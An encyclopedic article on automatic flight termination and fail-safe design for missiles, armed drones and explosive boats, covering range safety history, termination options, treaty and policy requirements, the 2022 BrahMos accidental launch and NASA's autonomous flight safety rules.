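# Automatic termination and fail-safe logic in autonomous and remotely piloted weapons

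## What automatic termination is

Automatic termination is the intentional ending of an uncrewed vehicle's mission by onboard equipment, without a human order at that moment. The vehicles are missiles, armed drones and explosive boats, and any of them can lose its way, its radio link or its stability while still carrying fuel and, often, a warhead. The equipment can end the mission by destroying the vehicle, cutting its thrust, disarming it or bringing it down. Automatic termination is a type of fail-safe design, in which a failure leaves the system in the least harmful state available. One example of fail-safe design is a lift brake that clamps when the power fails. The least harmful state is harder to find for a vehicle in flight, which cannot simply stop where it is.

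A flight termination system is separate equipment that ends a flight, either on command or by its own logic. The Range Commanders Council's *Flight Termination Systems Commonality Standard* (2025), which American military test ranges share, requires termination to be irrevocable once it starts.

### From sensor to actuator

Automatic termination has four steps. Sensors measure things such as position, speed, attitude (which way the vehicle points), battery voltage and the presence of a radio signal. A detector compares those measurements with their expected values and flags deviations. Decision logic selects a response, which may be to wait. An actuator then carries out the response. For example, a valve shuts off the fuel, a charge splits a motor casing, a servo drives a rudder hard over, or a relay stops a boat's engine.

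In the simplest systems, the detector and the decision logic are combined in a single threshold rule, which triggers when a measured quantity passes a set limit. Better-equipped systems separate the two because a deviation is only evidence of danger; a gust, for example, can push a working drone past a limit.

A hypothetical drone is on a test flight over the sea. It flies north at 40 metres a second along a corridor whose eastern edge lies six kilometres from a fishing town. Its rudder sticks and it turns east. The drone carries a termination unit that is separate from the autopilot and has its own battery. Range staff loaded a few rules into the unit before take-off. Such units exist for civil drones. *SAFEGUARD*, by Dill, Young and Hayhurst, describes a NASA system that enforces stay-in and stay-out regions, speed limits and altitude limits set before the flight.

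The satellite receiver and the inertial sensors, which track position from the drone's own accelerations and turns, both show the drone beyond the corridor's edge. The detector raises its flag only after ten such readings in a row, because one bad satellite fix could produce a single reading. Ten readings take about two seconds, during which the drone covers 80 metres. This requirement is called persistence. It specifies how long, or for how many samples in a row, a limit must be exceeded before the rule triggers.

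The decision logic now has a confirmed flag and nearly two and a half minutes before the drone could reach the town. It commands a turn back to the west. Twenty seconds later the heading has not changed, so the logic selects termination. The actuator stops the engine and pushes the elevator to its limit so that the drone cannot glide. It falls into the water about five kilometres short of the town.

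Automatic termination could fail here if the circumstances were slightly different. If both position sources shared a two-kilometre error, the unit could bring down a drone that was where it should be. If the corridor's edge lay 60 metres from the beach, requiring a breach to last two seconds before the unit acted would be too long a delay. If the elevator had seized along with the rudder, the drone might still have glided on towards the town even if the first three steps had worked.

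### The two errors

A false termination occurs when the system terminates a vehicle that was behaving as intended. A missed termination occurs when the system fails to terminate a vehicle that had deviated dangerously, or terminates it too late.

Late termination counts as a miss because, after some point in the flight, it can no longer help. On 29 May 1947 the US Army fired a rocket derived from the German V-2 from White Sands Proving Ground in New Mexico. It was supposed to fly north, but it crossed the border and came down outside Ciudad Juárez, Mexico, hurting nobody. According to the White Sands Missile Range Museum's *The V-2 Program* (2020), a faulty gyroscope turned the rocket at high altitude, apparently around the time the motor finished burning, and the emergency fuel cut-off had little or no effect.

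Range engineers would explain the effect of cutting a rocket's thrust using the predicted impact point, which is where the vehicle would hit the surface if its thrust stopped now. Early in a flight, this point is close to the launch pad, and cutting the thrust keeps it there. By the end of the burn, the point has moved nearly as far as the rocket will travel, and there is no thrust left to cut.

Accounts of this flight conflict. Court (2020) writes in *The Hermes Program* that the rocket headed south immediately after take-off, which would have left far more time to act. Court identifies it as the first Hermes II, a classified missile project, and attributes much of the contradiction in the documents to the Army's efforts to keep secrets while explaining very visible launches to the public. The sources also disagree on the distance, which is 1.5 miles south of the city in the museum's account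 and four miles from its centre in *Safety Man*, a Time magazine report from those years. The museum's explanation of the failed cut-off is physically plausible, but it is an inference from the failure itself.

False and missed terminations harm different people. A false termination deprives the owner of the vehicle and the test data, and in combat it may also harm troops who were counting on the strike. A missed termination endangers people who live under the flight path and had no say in the launch. This helps explain why, on American ranges, the Range Commanders Council's standard gives control of the termination system to range safety staff rather than to the programme that owns the vehicle. The programme must formally accept, as a risk to its own mission, any single failure that could trigger the system by mistake.

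Carrying a crew changes how a termination system should respond to its own faults. NASA's *Considerations for Using Autonomous Flight Termination Software in Crewed Launch Vehicles* (2024) explains that systems for uncrewed launchers generally guard first against failing to destroy the vehicle, so many unrecoverable faults in the termination system itself lead straight to destruction. A crewed launcher must be able to suffer a single fault without being destroyed.

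A weapon has no crew, but terminating it at the wrong moment can still harm people beside or beneath it. In November 1946, a V-2 began gyrating violently just after take-off. The operators delayed the cut-off until the rocket had cleared the base's living quarters, then brought it down inside the range, according to the White Sands Missile Range Museum. In June 1951, another V-2 blew up with its tail perhaps six inches off the ground, after pins in a firing circuit touched live contacts on the launch equipment. The charges that went off were meant to split the rocket during its descent so that the instruments could land softly. They were not for range safety, but explosives carried for a destruct system pose the same hazard to the launch crew.

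### Command, rule and timer

A termination can start with a person, a rule or a clock.

In a command system, an operator follows the vehicle by radar, telescope or telemetry (status data the vehicle radios back) and sends a coded signal if they judge the vehicle dangerous. The Range Commanders Council's standard requires the receiver to process a valid arming command before it accepts the command to terminate, which makes an accidental trigger less likely. The operator can take account of circumstances that nobody foresaw, but the method needs good tracking, a radio link that still works, and a few seconds for the operator to react.

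An autonomous flight termination unit is an onboard computer that decides whether to end a flight using its own sensors and stored rules. It can act in a fraction of a second and far beyond the reach of any ground station, but it can apply only rules written before launch and relies entirely on the data its sensors supply. Some onboard rules need no computer. For example, a rocket stage can carry a device that senses when the stage has broken away too early and sets off that stage's own charge. A receiver can also monitor its own link and terminate the flight if a steady signal from the ground disappears for longer than a preset time. The timer starts only when the signal is lost.

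A timer or self-destruct fuze starts counting at launch or soon after. When the time runs out, the warhead explodes or goes inert without any onboard check for deviation, whether the weapon has strayed, has missed, or is a second away from its target. Armies have long put such fuzes in anti-aircraft shells and missiles because a round that misses would otherwise fall live on the people it was meant to defend. Designers normally set the time longer than any useful flight, so false terminations should be rare, but a weapon that goes wrong early stays dangerous until the time is up. The timer does not affect where the weapon goes in the meantime.

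A vehicle may carry two or all three of these. The range standard allows for this and forbids a fail-safe circuit from blocking a termination that an operator or an onboard unit has commanded.

### Who is flying

The pilot of a remotely piloted vehicle steers it over a radio or satellite link, watches the results and will usually notice a deviation before any detector does. When this connection fails, which is called a lost link, the pilot can no longer steer or observe the vehicle.

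When its control signal stops, a vehicle without an autopilot soon falls. The Range Commanders Council's standard requires that such a vehicle then become unstable and unable to glide, so that it comes down inside the area the range has cleared. A vehicle with an autopilot flies on, level and steady, out of the cleared area and perhaps until its fuel runs out. The standard therefore requires a separate termination link for vehicles with autopilots, which must also stay inside the cleared area if that link is lost.

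Termination logic has less evidence of a fault to work with when a weapon navigates and selects targets itself. The weapon may be designed to operate without a radio link, in which case silence is normal and doesn't indicate a fault. A sharp turn may be a fault or an intended diversion to a new target, and nobody is watching to tell which. The logic has to rely on the onboard sensors to detect a problem, and those sensors may be what has failed.

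Flight rules also cannot catch targeting mistakes. A drone can stay inside its boundary, at the right height and speed, and then dive on a bus without breaking any of them. The termination logic that ranges use limits where a vehicle can come down, but a unit that checks only position, speed and attitude has no information about whether the vehicle has picked the right target.

### From the range officer to the onboard unit

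Range safety began with people watching rockets through telescopes. On 16 April 1946 the Army ended its first V-2 flight at White Sands after 19 seconds with a newly designed radio cut-off because a steering vane had broken, according to the White Sands Missile Range Museum. After two rockets strayed in May 1947, including the one at Juárez, the Army suspended firings and told its flight safety officer, Herbert Karsch, to devise something better. In the system he built, as Time describes it, two observers watched each rocket through screens marked with curved lines. If it crossed a line, Karsch could cut the fuel or, in bad cases, blow off the nose. An analogue computer was soon added to predict the impact point. The Air Force was in charge of range safety at Cape Canaveral from 1950, and for the Apollo launches its policies called for two command receivers on every active stage, according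 to *Moonport*, a history of the Apollo facilities. For decades the decision to end a flight was made on the ground. NASA then tried onboard rules in an aircraft test that Simpson describes, and on 5 April 2006 it flew an onboard system on a sounding rocket at White Sands. NASA's *Autonomous Flight Safety System* lists the aims as launching from places without range equipment, saving money and reacting faster. Space Launch Delta 30, the Space Force unit that runs the Western Range in California, told space launch companies on both coasts to switch to autonomous systems by 1 October 2025. The Range Commanders Council's 2025 standard sets no such deadline for weapons tests, and it lets an onboard unit replace the command link only with specific approval for each mission, vehicle and range.

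### Test ranges and combat

All of this happened on ranges, and the V-2 shows why. It flew a course fixed before launch and could not correct it. This was tolerable in wartime, because a rocket that missed its aim point still usually fell on enemy ground or in the sea. At White Sands, in a strip of desert that Time put at 90 miles by 35, an errant rocket could hit an American town. The Army therefore added the emergency cut-off to the V-2s it had turned into test vehicles.

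Three conditions on a range favor requiring a termination system. The vehicle is new or modified, so failures are likely. The range commander has a duty to protect the people outside the boundary. The range also has the means to act, with cleared ground, tracking equipment and a transmitter in view of the vehicle. Even there, the Range Commanders Council's standard applies only where the range safety office has decided that a vehicle needs a termination system.

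Many combat weapons carry no flight termination system, and others have only a self-destruct fuze or a simple instruction to follow if the link is lost. Engineers have already tested the design by the time it is used in combat, and much of the flight may pass over territory where the launching side worries less about a crash. The weapon is often far beyond the reach of any friendly transmitter, and an enemy who learns to imitate the termination command could end the flight. The equipment also takes up weight and space, and on test missiles it often sits where the warhead would go. A false termination is only an annoyance on a test range, but in combat it can leave soldiers without the strike they requested.

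Armed forces publish little about the termination logic in their combat weapons, and outsiders know it mainly from the versions used on test ranges. The case for leaving it out of combat weapons is stronger for a short-range missile fired across a front line than for a drone that flies for hours over its own side's towns and then along a neutral border. Such a drone endangers the same sort of people as a stray test vehicle does, but has no range safety officer watching it.

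## Choosing what the vehicle does when it terminates

A designer has to choose the action before writing any rule that triggers it. The options are to detonate the vehicle, cut its thrust, disarm its warhead, land or sink it, or have it circle, return to base or carry on. The last three keep the vehicle going and are included because ending a flight over the wrong place can hurt more people than the fault would have. The choice depends mostly on what the vehicle carries and what lies below it, both of which can change during a flight as fuel burns off, a warhead arms or the vehicle crosses a coastline.

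### The seven actions

Detonation can mean firing a small destruct charge that splits a fuel tank or motor casing so that the vehicle breaks up, or exploding the warhead in the air. Both work best high above empty sea or desert. The propellant burns or disperses there instead of exploding on impact, and a warhead that has already exploded leaves no dud for somebody to find. The pieces keep moving forward, however. If a missile flying level at 250 metres a second breaks up at 3,000 metres, a dense fragment takes about 25 seconds to fall (the square root of 2h/g, where h is the height and g the acceleration due to gravity). It would land some six kilometres ahead if the air did not slow it. Light pieces fall much shorter, so the designer has to consider a long strip of ground. A warhead that explodes low over a street harms the people below much as it would have harmed an enemy.

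Some payloads almost rule out detonation. In January 1966 an American bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs broke up over Palomares in Spain. The conventional explosive in two of the bombs went off when they hit the ground, scattering plutonium across the countryside but causing no nuclear explosion. A destruct charge next to a nuclear warhead could also scatter plutonium, and from a greater height, unless the design keeps the charge from setting off the warhead's own explosive. Detonating a chemical payload raises a similar problem, because the wind could carry the chemical to people nearby.

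Cutting the thrust suits a vehicle that then drops nearly straight down, such as a quadcopter over water or a rocket early in its burn over cleared ground. A winged drone keeps gliding with its engine off. If it moves ten metres forward for each metre of height it loses, it can travel 20 kilometres from a height of 2,000 metres unless something disrupts the glide. A solid-fuel motor has no valve to close, so the termination system has to open vents in the casing or split it to stop the thrust. Whatever the engine, the warhead and remaining fuel come down intact. An explosive boat with its engine stopped drifts with the wind and current, its explosives still live.

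Disarming the warhead early is nearly always worthwhile if the fault is real, because it greatly shrinks the area that a crash endangers. It does not reduce the vehicle's kinetic energy, which for a one-tonne missile at 250 metres a second is about 31 megajoules, roughly the energy released by 7.5 kilograms of TNT. Impact or fire can still set off the explosive, and whoever finds the wreck cannot tell a disarmed warhead from a live one. Disarming alone is a poor choice for an anti-aircraft missile above the city it defends, because the missile then falls on the city in one piece, whereas detonating it at altitude would break it into small fragments.

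Landing keeps the vehicle intact, which helps investigators, but also helps the enemy if the vehicle lands in territory they hold. It requires working controls and a clear place to land. An unarmed surveillance drone can reasonably land in a field, but an armed one becomes an unexploded bomb that people will walk over to look at. Sinking is the equivalent for a boat. In deep water it takes the explosive out of the way of ships, but in a harbour or on a fishing ground an anchor or trawl net can strike the explosive. A hull packed with buoyant foam may not sink.

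Circling makes sense when the problem may be temporary, such as a short radio dropout, and the ground below is empty. It burns fuel, so the designer still has to decide what the drone does when the fuel runs out. If the drone's position estimate is wrong, it may be circling over a town. Missiles on ballistic paths cannot circle.

Returning to the launch point suits an unarmed drone with reliable navigation. A drone with a live warhead endangers the launch crew if it returns, and it may have to fly through friendly air defences whose operators have no reason to expect it.

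Carrying on is right when a false alarm is more likely than a real fault in the vehicle, or when every alternative is worse. A missile that must cross a village to reach a military depot may do less harm by flying its last ten seconds than by falling short. Carrying on is the worst response to a navigation failure, because the weapon then arrives armed somewhere other than its target.

Each of the seven actions is therefore a bad choice somewhere, and whether one is fail-safe depends on the payload and what the vehicle is over.

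### One drone, four options

A rough calculation with invented figures shows how much the order and combination of actions can matter. Range safety analysts estimate the harm from a crash by multiplying its casualty area (the ground on which it would kill or badly injure anyone present) by the population density. Suppose an armed drone develops engine trouble over a suburb with 2,000 people per square kilometre, and farmland with 20 per square kilometre is a few minutes ahead. The casualty area is 50 square metres if the drone crashes disarmed and 5,000 if the warhead explodes on impact. The engine has a one-in-five chance of failing before the drone clears the suburb.

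| Option | Expected casualties |
|---|---|
| Come down now, armed | 10 |
| Fly on to farmland, armed | 2.08 |
| Come down now, disarmed | 0.1 |
| Disarm, then fly on to farmland | 0.021 |

Disarming cuts the expected harm by a factor of about a hundred, whether the drone comes down in the suburb or on emptier ground. Flying on to emptier ground cuts it by a factor of about five, because most of the remaining harm comes from the chance that the engine fails over the suburb. Expected harm is lowest if the drone disarms first and then flies on.

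That ranking depends on the drone being able to locate the farmland. If its position estimate is wrong, it might instead fly to a city centre with 10,000 people per square kilometre, where even a disarmed crash would cause 0.5 expected casualties. Assuming the engine lasts, coming down in the suburb at once is better if the chance of ending up over the centre is more than about one in five. Over open sea, expected casualties are close to zero for all four options, so other factors start to matter, such as whether a live warhead is left floating in a shipping lane.

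### What treaties ask of weapons out of control

Governments first tackled this problem at sea. Mines from the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05 kept killing Chinese sailors and fishermen after it ended, and China's delegate raised the deaths at the 1907 Hague peace conference. The conference produced Convention VIII, on automatic contact mines, which explode when a ship touches them. Article 1, in the text published by the State Department, bans unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour after whoever laid them loses control of them. It also bans anchored mines that stay live after breaking loose, and torpedoes that stay live after missing.

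The article specifies the result but lets the designer choose the method. A mine could flood and sink, or its firing circuit could stop working. The one-hour limit is reasonable for a drifting mine, which moves less than two kilometres in that time in a one-knot current. An explosive boat with its engine still running at 20 knots would cover 37 kilometres. Nobody at the conference was thinking of a boat that steers itself, and it is unclear whether such a boat counts as a torpedo, a mine or neither.

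The convention's legal force is also limited, because it applies only if every state fighting the war has joined it. A history of the treaty, *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, finds that the convention has never strictly applied in any war since 1907, though it has influenced customary law, the unwritten rules that bind states through their general practice. The *San Remo Manual* of 1994, a restatement of the law of naval warfare by a group of experts, keeps the one-hour limit for free-floating mines and says that torpedoes must sink or otherwise become harmless at the end of their run.

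On land, the United Nations' *Amended Protocol II* (1996) sets numerical requirements based on the same idea. The protocol covers mines, booby-traps and similar devices. It is part of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons with excessive or indiscriminate effects. The protocol came into force on 3 December 1998 and has 106 parties, according to its entry in the UN treaty register, the United Nations' *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines*.

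CCW Amended Protocol II distinguishes between self-destruction and self-deactivation in mines. In the copy held by the National Security Archive, a self-destruction mechanism is an automatic device, built in or attached, that ensures the munition's destruction. A munition self-deactivates when a part it needs to work, such as a battery, irreversibly runs out. The protocol's Technical Annex sets limits for both in anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter from a distance, and in hand-laid ones outside marked and guarded areas. No more than 10% of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days. With back-up deactivation included, no more than one in 1,000 may still function as a mine after 120 days.

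For 10,000 activated mines, this allows up to 1,000 to remain after 30 days and up to 10 to still function after 120 days. If 1,000 remain, the back-up must disable at least 990 of them, a failure rate of no more than 1%. If a better self-destruct mechanism leaves only 200, the back-up can fail in up to 5% of them and still meet the 120-day limit.

The back-up's failure rate has to be measured on mines whose self-destruct has already failed, because one defect could disable both mechanisms. If a shared battery dies early, the mine cannot destroy itself, but this is fairly harmless if the mine also needs the battery to fire. A defect that stops the destruct circuit but leaves the battery working for years would be much worse, because the mine could still fire.

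The annex also sets no figure for the time between day 30 and day 120, so all 1,000 leftover mines could stay live for three more months. After that, deminers could face 990 dead mines and 10 live ones that look the same, and they would have to treat every one as live.

Thirty days is far too long for a missile or a drone, but the arrangement of two mechanisms carries over well. One destroys the weapon, and the other disables it without having to act, because a component it needs, such as a battery, runs out. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions applies this arrangement to guided weapons. It exempts a munition from its ban only if the munition has fewer than ten submunitions, and each one weighs more than four kilograms, can detect and engage a single target, and has both electronic self-destruction and electronic self-deactivation.

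No treaty sets comparable figures for missiles and armed drones in general, but the ordinary law of armed conflict still applies to them. Article 57 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one, or that the attack can be expected to cause excessive civilian harm. This duty falls on people, and they cannot carry it out after launching a weapon they cannot contact. The article does not expressly require them to fit the weapon with a means of cancelling or suspending the attack.

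### The American directive

American policy comes closer to requiring termination logic in combat weapons. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, requires testing to show that a weapon with autonomous or semi-autonomous functions completes its engagements within a time, an area and other limits that match what its commander and operator intend. A weapon that cannot do so must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing the engagement", as quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026).

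Ending an engagement, which is an attack on a target, is different from ending a flight. A drone has terminated the engagement if it breaks off its attack and circles until its fuel runs out, or if it drops a live warhead into a field. This part of the directive doesn't specify where the vehicle must come down or in what state, which are a range safety officer's main concerns. The option of asking the operator also requires a working link, so without one the weapon can only stop attacking.

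Other parts of the directive relate less directly to the termination action. It requires systems robust enough to minimise the probability and consequences of failures, and those consequences surely include what happens on the ground. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reports that the directive also expects anti-tamper mechanisms and cybersecurity, partly to reduce the risk of adversary interference.

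According to the Congressional Research Service, the directive excludes mines, unguided munitions, unarmed platforms and munitions that an operator steers by hand, such as laser-guided and wire-guided ones. For the weapons it does cover, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior-level review in cases of urgent military need, but the ordinary weapons review still applies.

The text may soon change, or may already have changed. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days and annual reviews after that. *Defining Autonomy*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, dates the memorandum to 5 June 2026, which put the deadline at 3 September. On 13 August the Department of War's public register, *DoW Issuances*, still listed the January 2023 version with no recorded changes. CSIS wants the definition of an autonomous weapon to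 include the software that combines sensor data and selects targets. If the department took that advice, terminating an engagement might mean stopping a program on a server while the missile it had already sent kept flying.

### The Geneva talks

For more than a decade, states have also used the CCW to discuss lethal autonomous weapons systems, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. In 2024 the chair of the expert group introduced a "rolling text" of possible rules, according to his account in a United Nations transcript. The version of 18 December 2025 (CCW GGE LAWS, 2025) would require states to make sure that someone can switch these weapons off in time "and/or" that the weapons carry a mechanism to destroy, deactivate or neutralise themselves.

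The "and/or" gives designers a lot of freedom. A weapon that an operator can switch off promptly would comply without any onboard mechanism, and a weapon beyond anyone's reach would comply if it carried a self-destruct timer. Under the clause, destroying a weapon and making it inert are interchangeable, although they have very different results over a town or a shipping lane. Neighbouring clauses do more to limit where a failure can happen. They restrict the duration, the area and the number of engagements, and prevent the weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention.

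On 5 September 2026, 128 countries agreed on a text that replaced that draft, according to *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), an AFP report in The Express Tribune. The new text was not public when the agreement was announced, so the December clause is evidence of what negotiators were considering, and the final wording may differ. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) explains that the agreement covered the elements of a possible instrument but left its legal nature open. Some states wanted it to stay that way. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye's delegate said that the text's references to control and human judgment set no new legal standards, and that the group's work should not become a step towards a binding treaty.

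States at the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which ended in Geneva early on 21 November 2026, gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be a binding protocol. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement", while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters, reports that around 100 countries had wanted binding rules fairly soon and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this. The CCW works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision.

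No CCW rule specific to autonomous weapons currently requires a termination mechanism, and the talks may not produce even a non-binding rule before 2028. Until then, the armed forces that buy the weapons decide whether to fit one. For missiles, their main objection to an in-flight destruct mechanism has been that the enemy might use it.

### Destroying a missile after an unauthorised launch

Sherman Frankel, a physicist at the University of Pennsylvania, addressed that objection in *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction* (1990). Locks, codes and two-person rules work only before launch, and if they fail, nobody can call the missile back. Test missiles already carried receivers that let a range officer destroy them in flight, and Frankel proposed giving the owners of deployed nuclear missiles the same ability. An intercontinental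 missile flies for about half an hour, which leaves some time to discover the mistake and send a command. But the engines burn for only the first few minutes, and a destruct device on the rocket stages is useless after that, so the designer has to put one on the part that carries the warheads.

An enemy that learned the destruct codes could destroy a retaliatory strike in flight. Even a suspicion that this was possible might weaken deterrence, which depends on the enemy believing that retaliation would arrive.

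Frankel's answer was to use cryptography, so that the missile would respond only to a secret code that an enemy could not realistically guess. The odds of guessing such a code are indeed low. With a 64-bit code, an attacker who tried a billion codes a second for half an hour would have about one chance in ten million of finding the right one. A receiver that accepts only a few attempts would make the odds far smaller, and giving each missile its own code would keep one leak from exposing the whole force.

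Theft and faulty design are harder to answer. A stolen destruct code works from anywhere within radio range, because the vehicle has to receive outside signals, whereas a stolen launch code is of little use without access to the launcher. Frankel's reply therefore deals well with an enemy who guesses the code, but less well with one who gets it through bribery. How much this matters depends on how likely an unauthorised launch is compared with an unnoticed theft, and there is no good public evidence on either.

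A different design uses no radio, so an enemy has no receiver to attack. The missile destroys itself soon after launch unless its crew has entered a valid authorisation beforehand. However, a faulty device could destroy missiles launched on a genuine order, and nobody could stop a missile launched on a valid order that turned out to be a mistake.

Neither the United States nor Russia is publicly known to have fitted a destruct system to its deployed nuclear missiles. In 1994 they agreed to the cheaper measure of not aiming them at each other day to day. The United States set its land-based missiles to fall in the open ocean by default. This lets a missile complete its flight to a harmless place, and gives an enemy no destruct system to trigger. However, crews can quickly restore the wartime targets, and Bruce Blair, a former American launch officer, argued that a Russian missile launched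 by accident would revert to its wartime target.

### India's accidental launch in March 2022

On 9 March 2022 an Indian BrahMos, a supersonic cruise missile developed with Russia, flew into Pakistan and crashed near the town of Mian Channu, damaging property but killing nobody. Two days later India's Ministry of Defence said that a technical malfunction during routine maintenance had caused an accidental firing. In August the air force dismissed three officers for departing from standard procedures. It later said in court that the crew had left the missiles' combat connectors attached to a junction box.

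Pakistan's military gave the fullest account of the flight. It said the missile was unarmed and flew at 40,000 feet, first heading for an Indian firing range and then turning towards Pakistan. The missile flew for six minutes and 46 seconds, the last three minutes and 44 seconds inside Pakistan, and came down 124 kilometres past the border. India has not published its own track, so these figures come only from Pakistan.

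Pakistan's foreign ministry asked publicly whether the missile had a self-destruct mechanism and, if so, why it had not worked. India did not answer in its public statements. The missile may have had no such mechanism, it may have had one that failed, or nobody with the authority to use the mechanism may have activated it in time. The missile's flight to the ground is consistent with all three. Evidence that BrahMos missiles carry destruct equipment on test ranges would not settle the question, because operational versions often omit that equipment.

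Frankel's idea fits the incident in one important way. The missile may well have followed its stored instructions exactly. If so, an onboard rule that compared the flight with the planned route would not have detected a fault, because the fault was that nobody had meant to launch the missile. A person who knew this could have sent a command, and the launch crew presumably knew within seconds. A rule that made the missile destroy itself without a valid authorisation might also have worked, unless the accident itself had supplied the authorisation.

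Radio range was probably not an obstacle. At 40,000 feet, the missile would have been above the horizon for a transmitter up to about 450 kilometres away, which is likely to cover the whole flight. At 15 metres above the ground, where cruise missiles can fly to avoid radar, the distance is only about 16 kilometres for a transmitter at ground level.

By Pakistan's figures, the missile spent about 182 seconds over India. Debris from 40,000 feet takes at least 50 seconds to fall, and heavy pieces could travel nearly as far forward in that time as the intact missile would have. To be fairly sure of keeping them out of Pakistan, India would have had to send the command within about 130 seconds of launch. A duty officer with the code and standing permission to use it could do that, but a chain of telephone calls to a senior commander would probably take too long.

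Destroying the missile over India would have dropped wreckage on farms and villages, and might have done more physical harm than the actual crash, which killed nobody. The reason to destroy it anyway was the danger of war between India and Pakistan, both nuclear-armed. The missile's warhead was unarmed, but this did little to reduce that danger because Pakistan's air defence crews could not tell from the ground whether it was armed.

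The objection that an enemy could use the command seems weaker here than it did for Frankel's missiles. Pakistan would have had good reason to want India's command to work. In a war, an enemy with the codes could have stopped a conventional strike, which would be serious but less so than disabling a nuclear deterrent. The incident doesn't show how hard those codes would be to steal, though, and an air force that expects to fire many such missiles could reasonably worry more about theft than about another maintenance accident.

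## Writing the fixed rules

Once a designer has chosen what the vehicle will do, someone must write the conditions that trigger that action. The best public examples come from American test ranges. Bull and Lanzi's *An Autonomous Flight Safety System* describes the rule types in a prototype that NASA began developing in 2002 to do a range officer's job on board the vehicle. The Range Commanders Council's standard specifies when any such unit must end a flight and when it must not, but leaves the detailed rules to each mission.

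The NASA team reduced range officers' existing practice to four types of rule: boundaries, gates, limits on a measured quantity, and a limit on how long the vehicle may fly without valid data. Earlier, cruder onboard systems on Israel's Arrow interceptor and certain Russian launchers could end the flight when pitch, yaw or heading passed a set limit. Bull and Lanzi report that these systems protected the public adequately only over very remote ocean.

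### Boundaries and impact points

A boundary rule requires the vehicle to stay inside or outside a closed curve, which is stored as a table of coordinates. To test a point, the software draws a straight line from it and counts how often the line crosses the curve. An odd count means the point is inside. On every cycle the software also calculates the distance to the nearest part of the curve, as Lanzi and his colleague James Simpson explain in Tech Briefs (2010), a NASA magazine. The rule-writer can apply the test to the vehicle's present position or to its predicted impact point, and the choice matters a great deal for anything fast or high.

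Suppose a missile is flying level at 250 metres a second, 2,000 metres above the sea, straight towards a boundary that its wreckage must not cross. The missile covers 300 metres in the 1.2 seconds the termination system needs to sense the deviation, confirm it and decide. The system then cuts the thrust, and the missile falls for √(2h/g), or about 20.2 seconds. Without drag it keeps its forward speed, which adds 5,050 metres. The rule therefore has to trigger about 5.35 kilometres before the boundary.

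If a rule used the missile's present position and its line were drawn at the boundary, it would trigger as the missile crossed, and the wreck would land 5.35 kilometres beyond the boundary. Moving the line 5.35 kilometres inwards would work for this flight, but that line would be wrong for other flights at the same speed.

| Flight at 250 m/s | Distance from the boundary at which the rule must trigger |
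|---|---|
| Level at 2,000 m, straight towards the boundary | 5.35 km |
| Level at 500 m, straight towards the boundary | 2.8 km |
| Climbing at 45° through 2,000 m, towards the boundary | 8.3 km |
| Level at 2,000 m, parallel to the boundary | None |

With the line at 5.35 kilometres, the unit would bring down the low missile 2.5 kilometres sooner than necessary. It would also terminate a missile flying harmlessly parallel to the boundary, five kilometres from it. The climbing missile's wreckage would land about three kilometres beyond the boundary.

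A rule based on the predicted impact point works for all of these flights, because the calculation includes height, speed and direction. Without drag, the point lies v(w + √(w² + 2gh))/g ahead of the vehicle, where v is the horizontal speed, w the rate of climb and h the height. The rule-writer only has to add a margin for how far the point moves during the 1.2-second delay, which is 300 metres in level flight and about 350 in the climb.

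The formula is still too simple for real use. NASA's briefing slides on the prototype warn that an impact point calculated for a vacuum is not enough for safety decisions. Drag makes most wreckage fall short of the point, so it could land on a village the vehicle has just passed over. A tailwind or an intact wing can carry pieces beyond the point. A rule-writer can allow for these effects by adding margin or by using a better model of the fall, which takes the onboard computer longer to run.

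A faster decision helps only modestly in this example. General Atomics, an American defence contractor, claims in its patent application *Autonomous Flight Safety System* (2023) that a human officer takes two to three seconds to respond and an onboard system about half a second. At 250 metres a second, the missile travels 375 to 625 metres in the time saved, compared with five kilometres during its fall. A fast response matters much more for a large rocket late in its burn, when the predicted impact point can move several kilometres in a second.

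### Checkpoints, missing data and tumbling

The NASA system uses gates to detect a vehicle that stays on course but flies badly, which a boundary cannot do. A gate is a line between two points on the map, and the software checks whether the line from the vehicle's previous position to its current one crosses it. A rule can require the vehicle to cross a gate by a certain time, or forbid it from crossing the gate at all. A gate can also move. If it follows the planned route at the slowest acceptable speed, a vehicle that falls behind it has lost too much performance to continue.

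A moving gate detected a real failure in March 2007, when NASA's prototype flew on a Falcon 1, a small SpaceX rocket. The prototype was not connected to any explosives. The rocket did not reach orbit, and Bull and Lanzi report that both of the prototype's processors issued the termination command after the rocket violated a moving gate. The team had written that rule for erratic flight that stays in the intended vertical plane, which a boundary to the left or right would not detect.

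All of these rules depend on knowing where the vehicle is. If valid data stops arriving, the unit can wait only for what range officers call the green time, the longest the vehicle can fly unobserved without any chance of reaching a protected area. NASA's software uses the vehicle's last known state and acceleration to calculate the impact point's maximum possible speed. If the point was ten kilometres inside the boundary and could move at no more than 500 metres a second, the green time is 20 seconds, less the time the termination system takes to act. If the point was one kilometre inside, the green time is under two seconds.

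The Range Commanders Council's standard requires termination within the green time once all tracking data is lost. The range may fix this time before the flight or let the unit compute it during the flight. Gaps in tracking are common, which is a reason not to terminate at the first one, even though that would be simpler. On NASA's first rocket test, in 2006, one of the two satellite receivers lost its signal at ignition and never regained it in flight, according to NASA's slides, but the rules still performed as expected.

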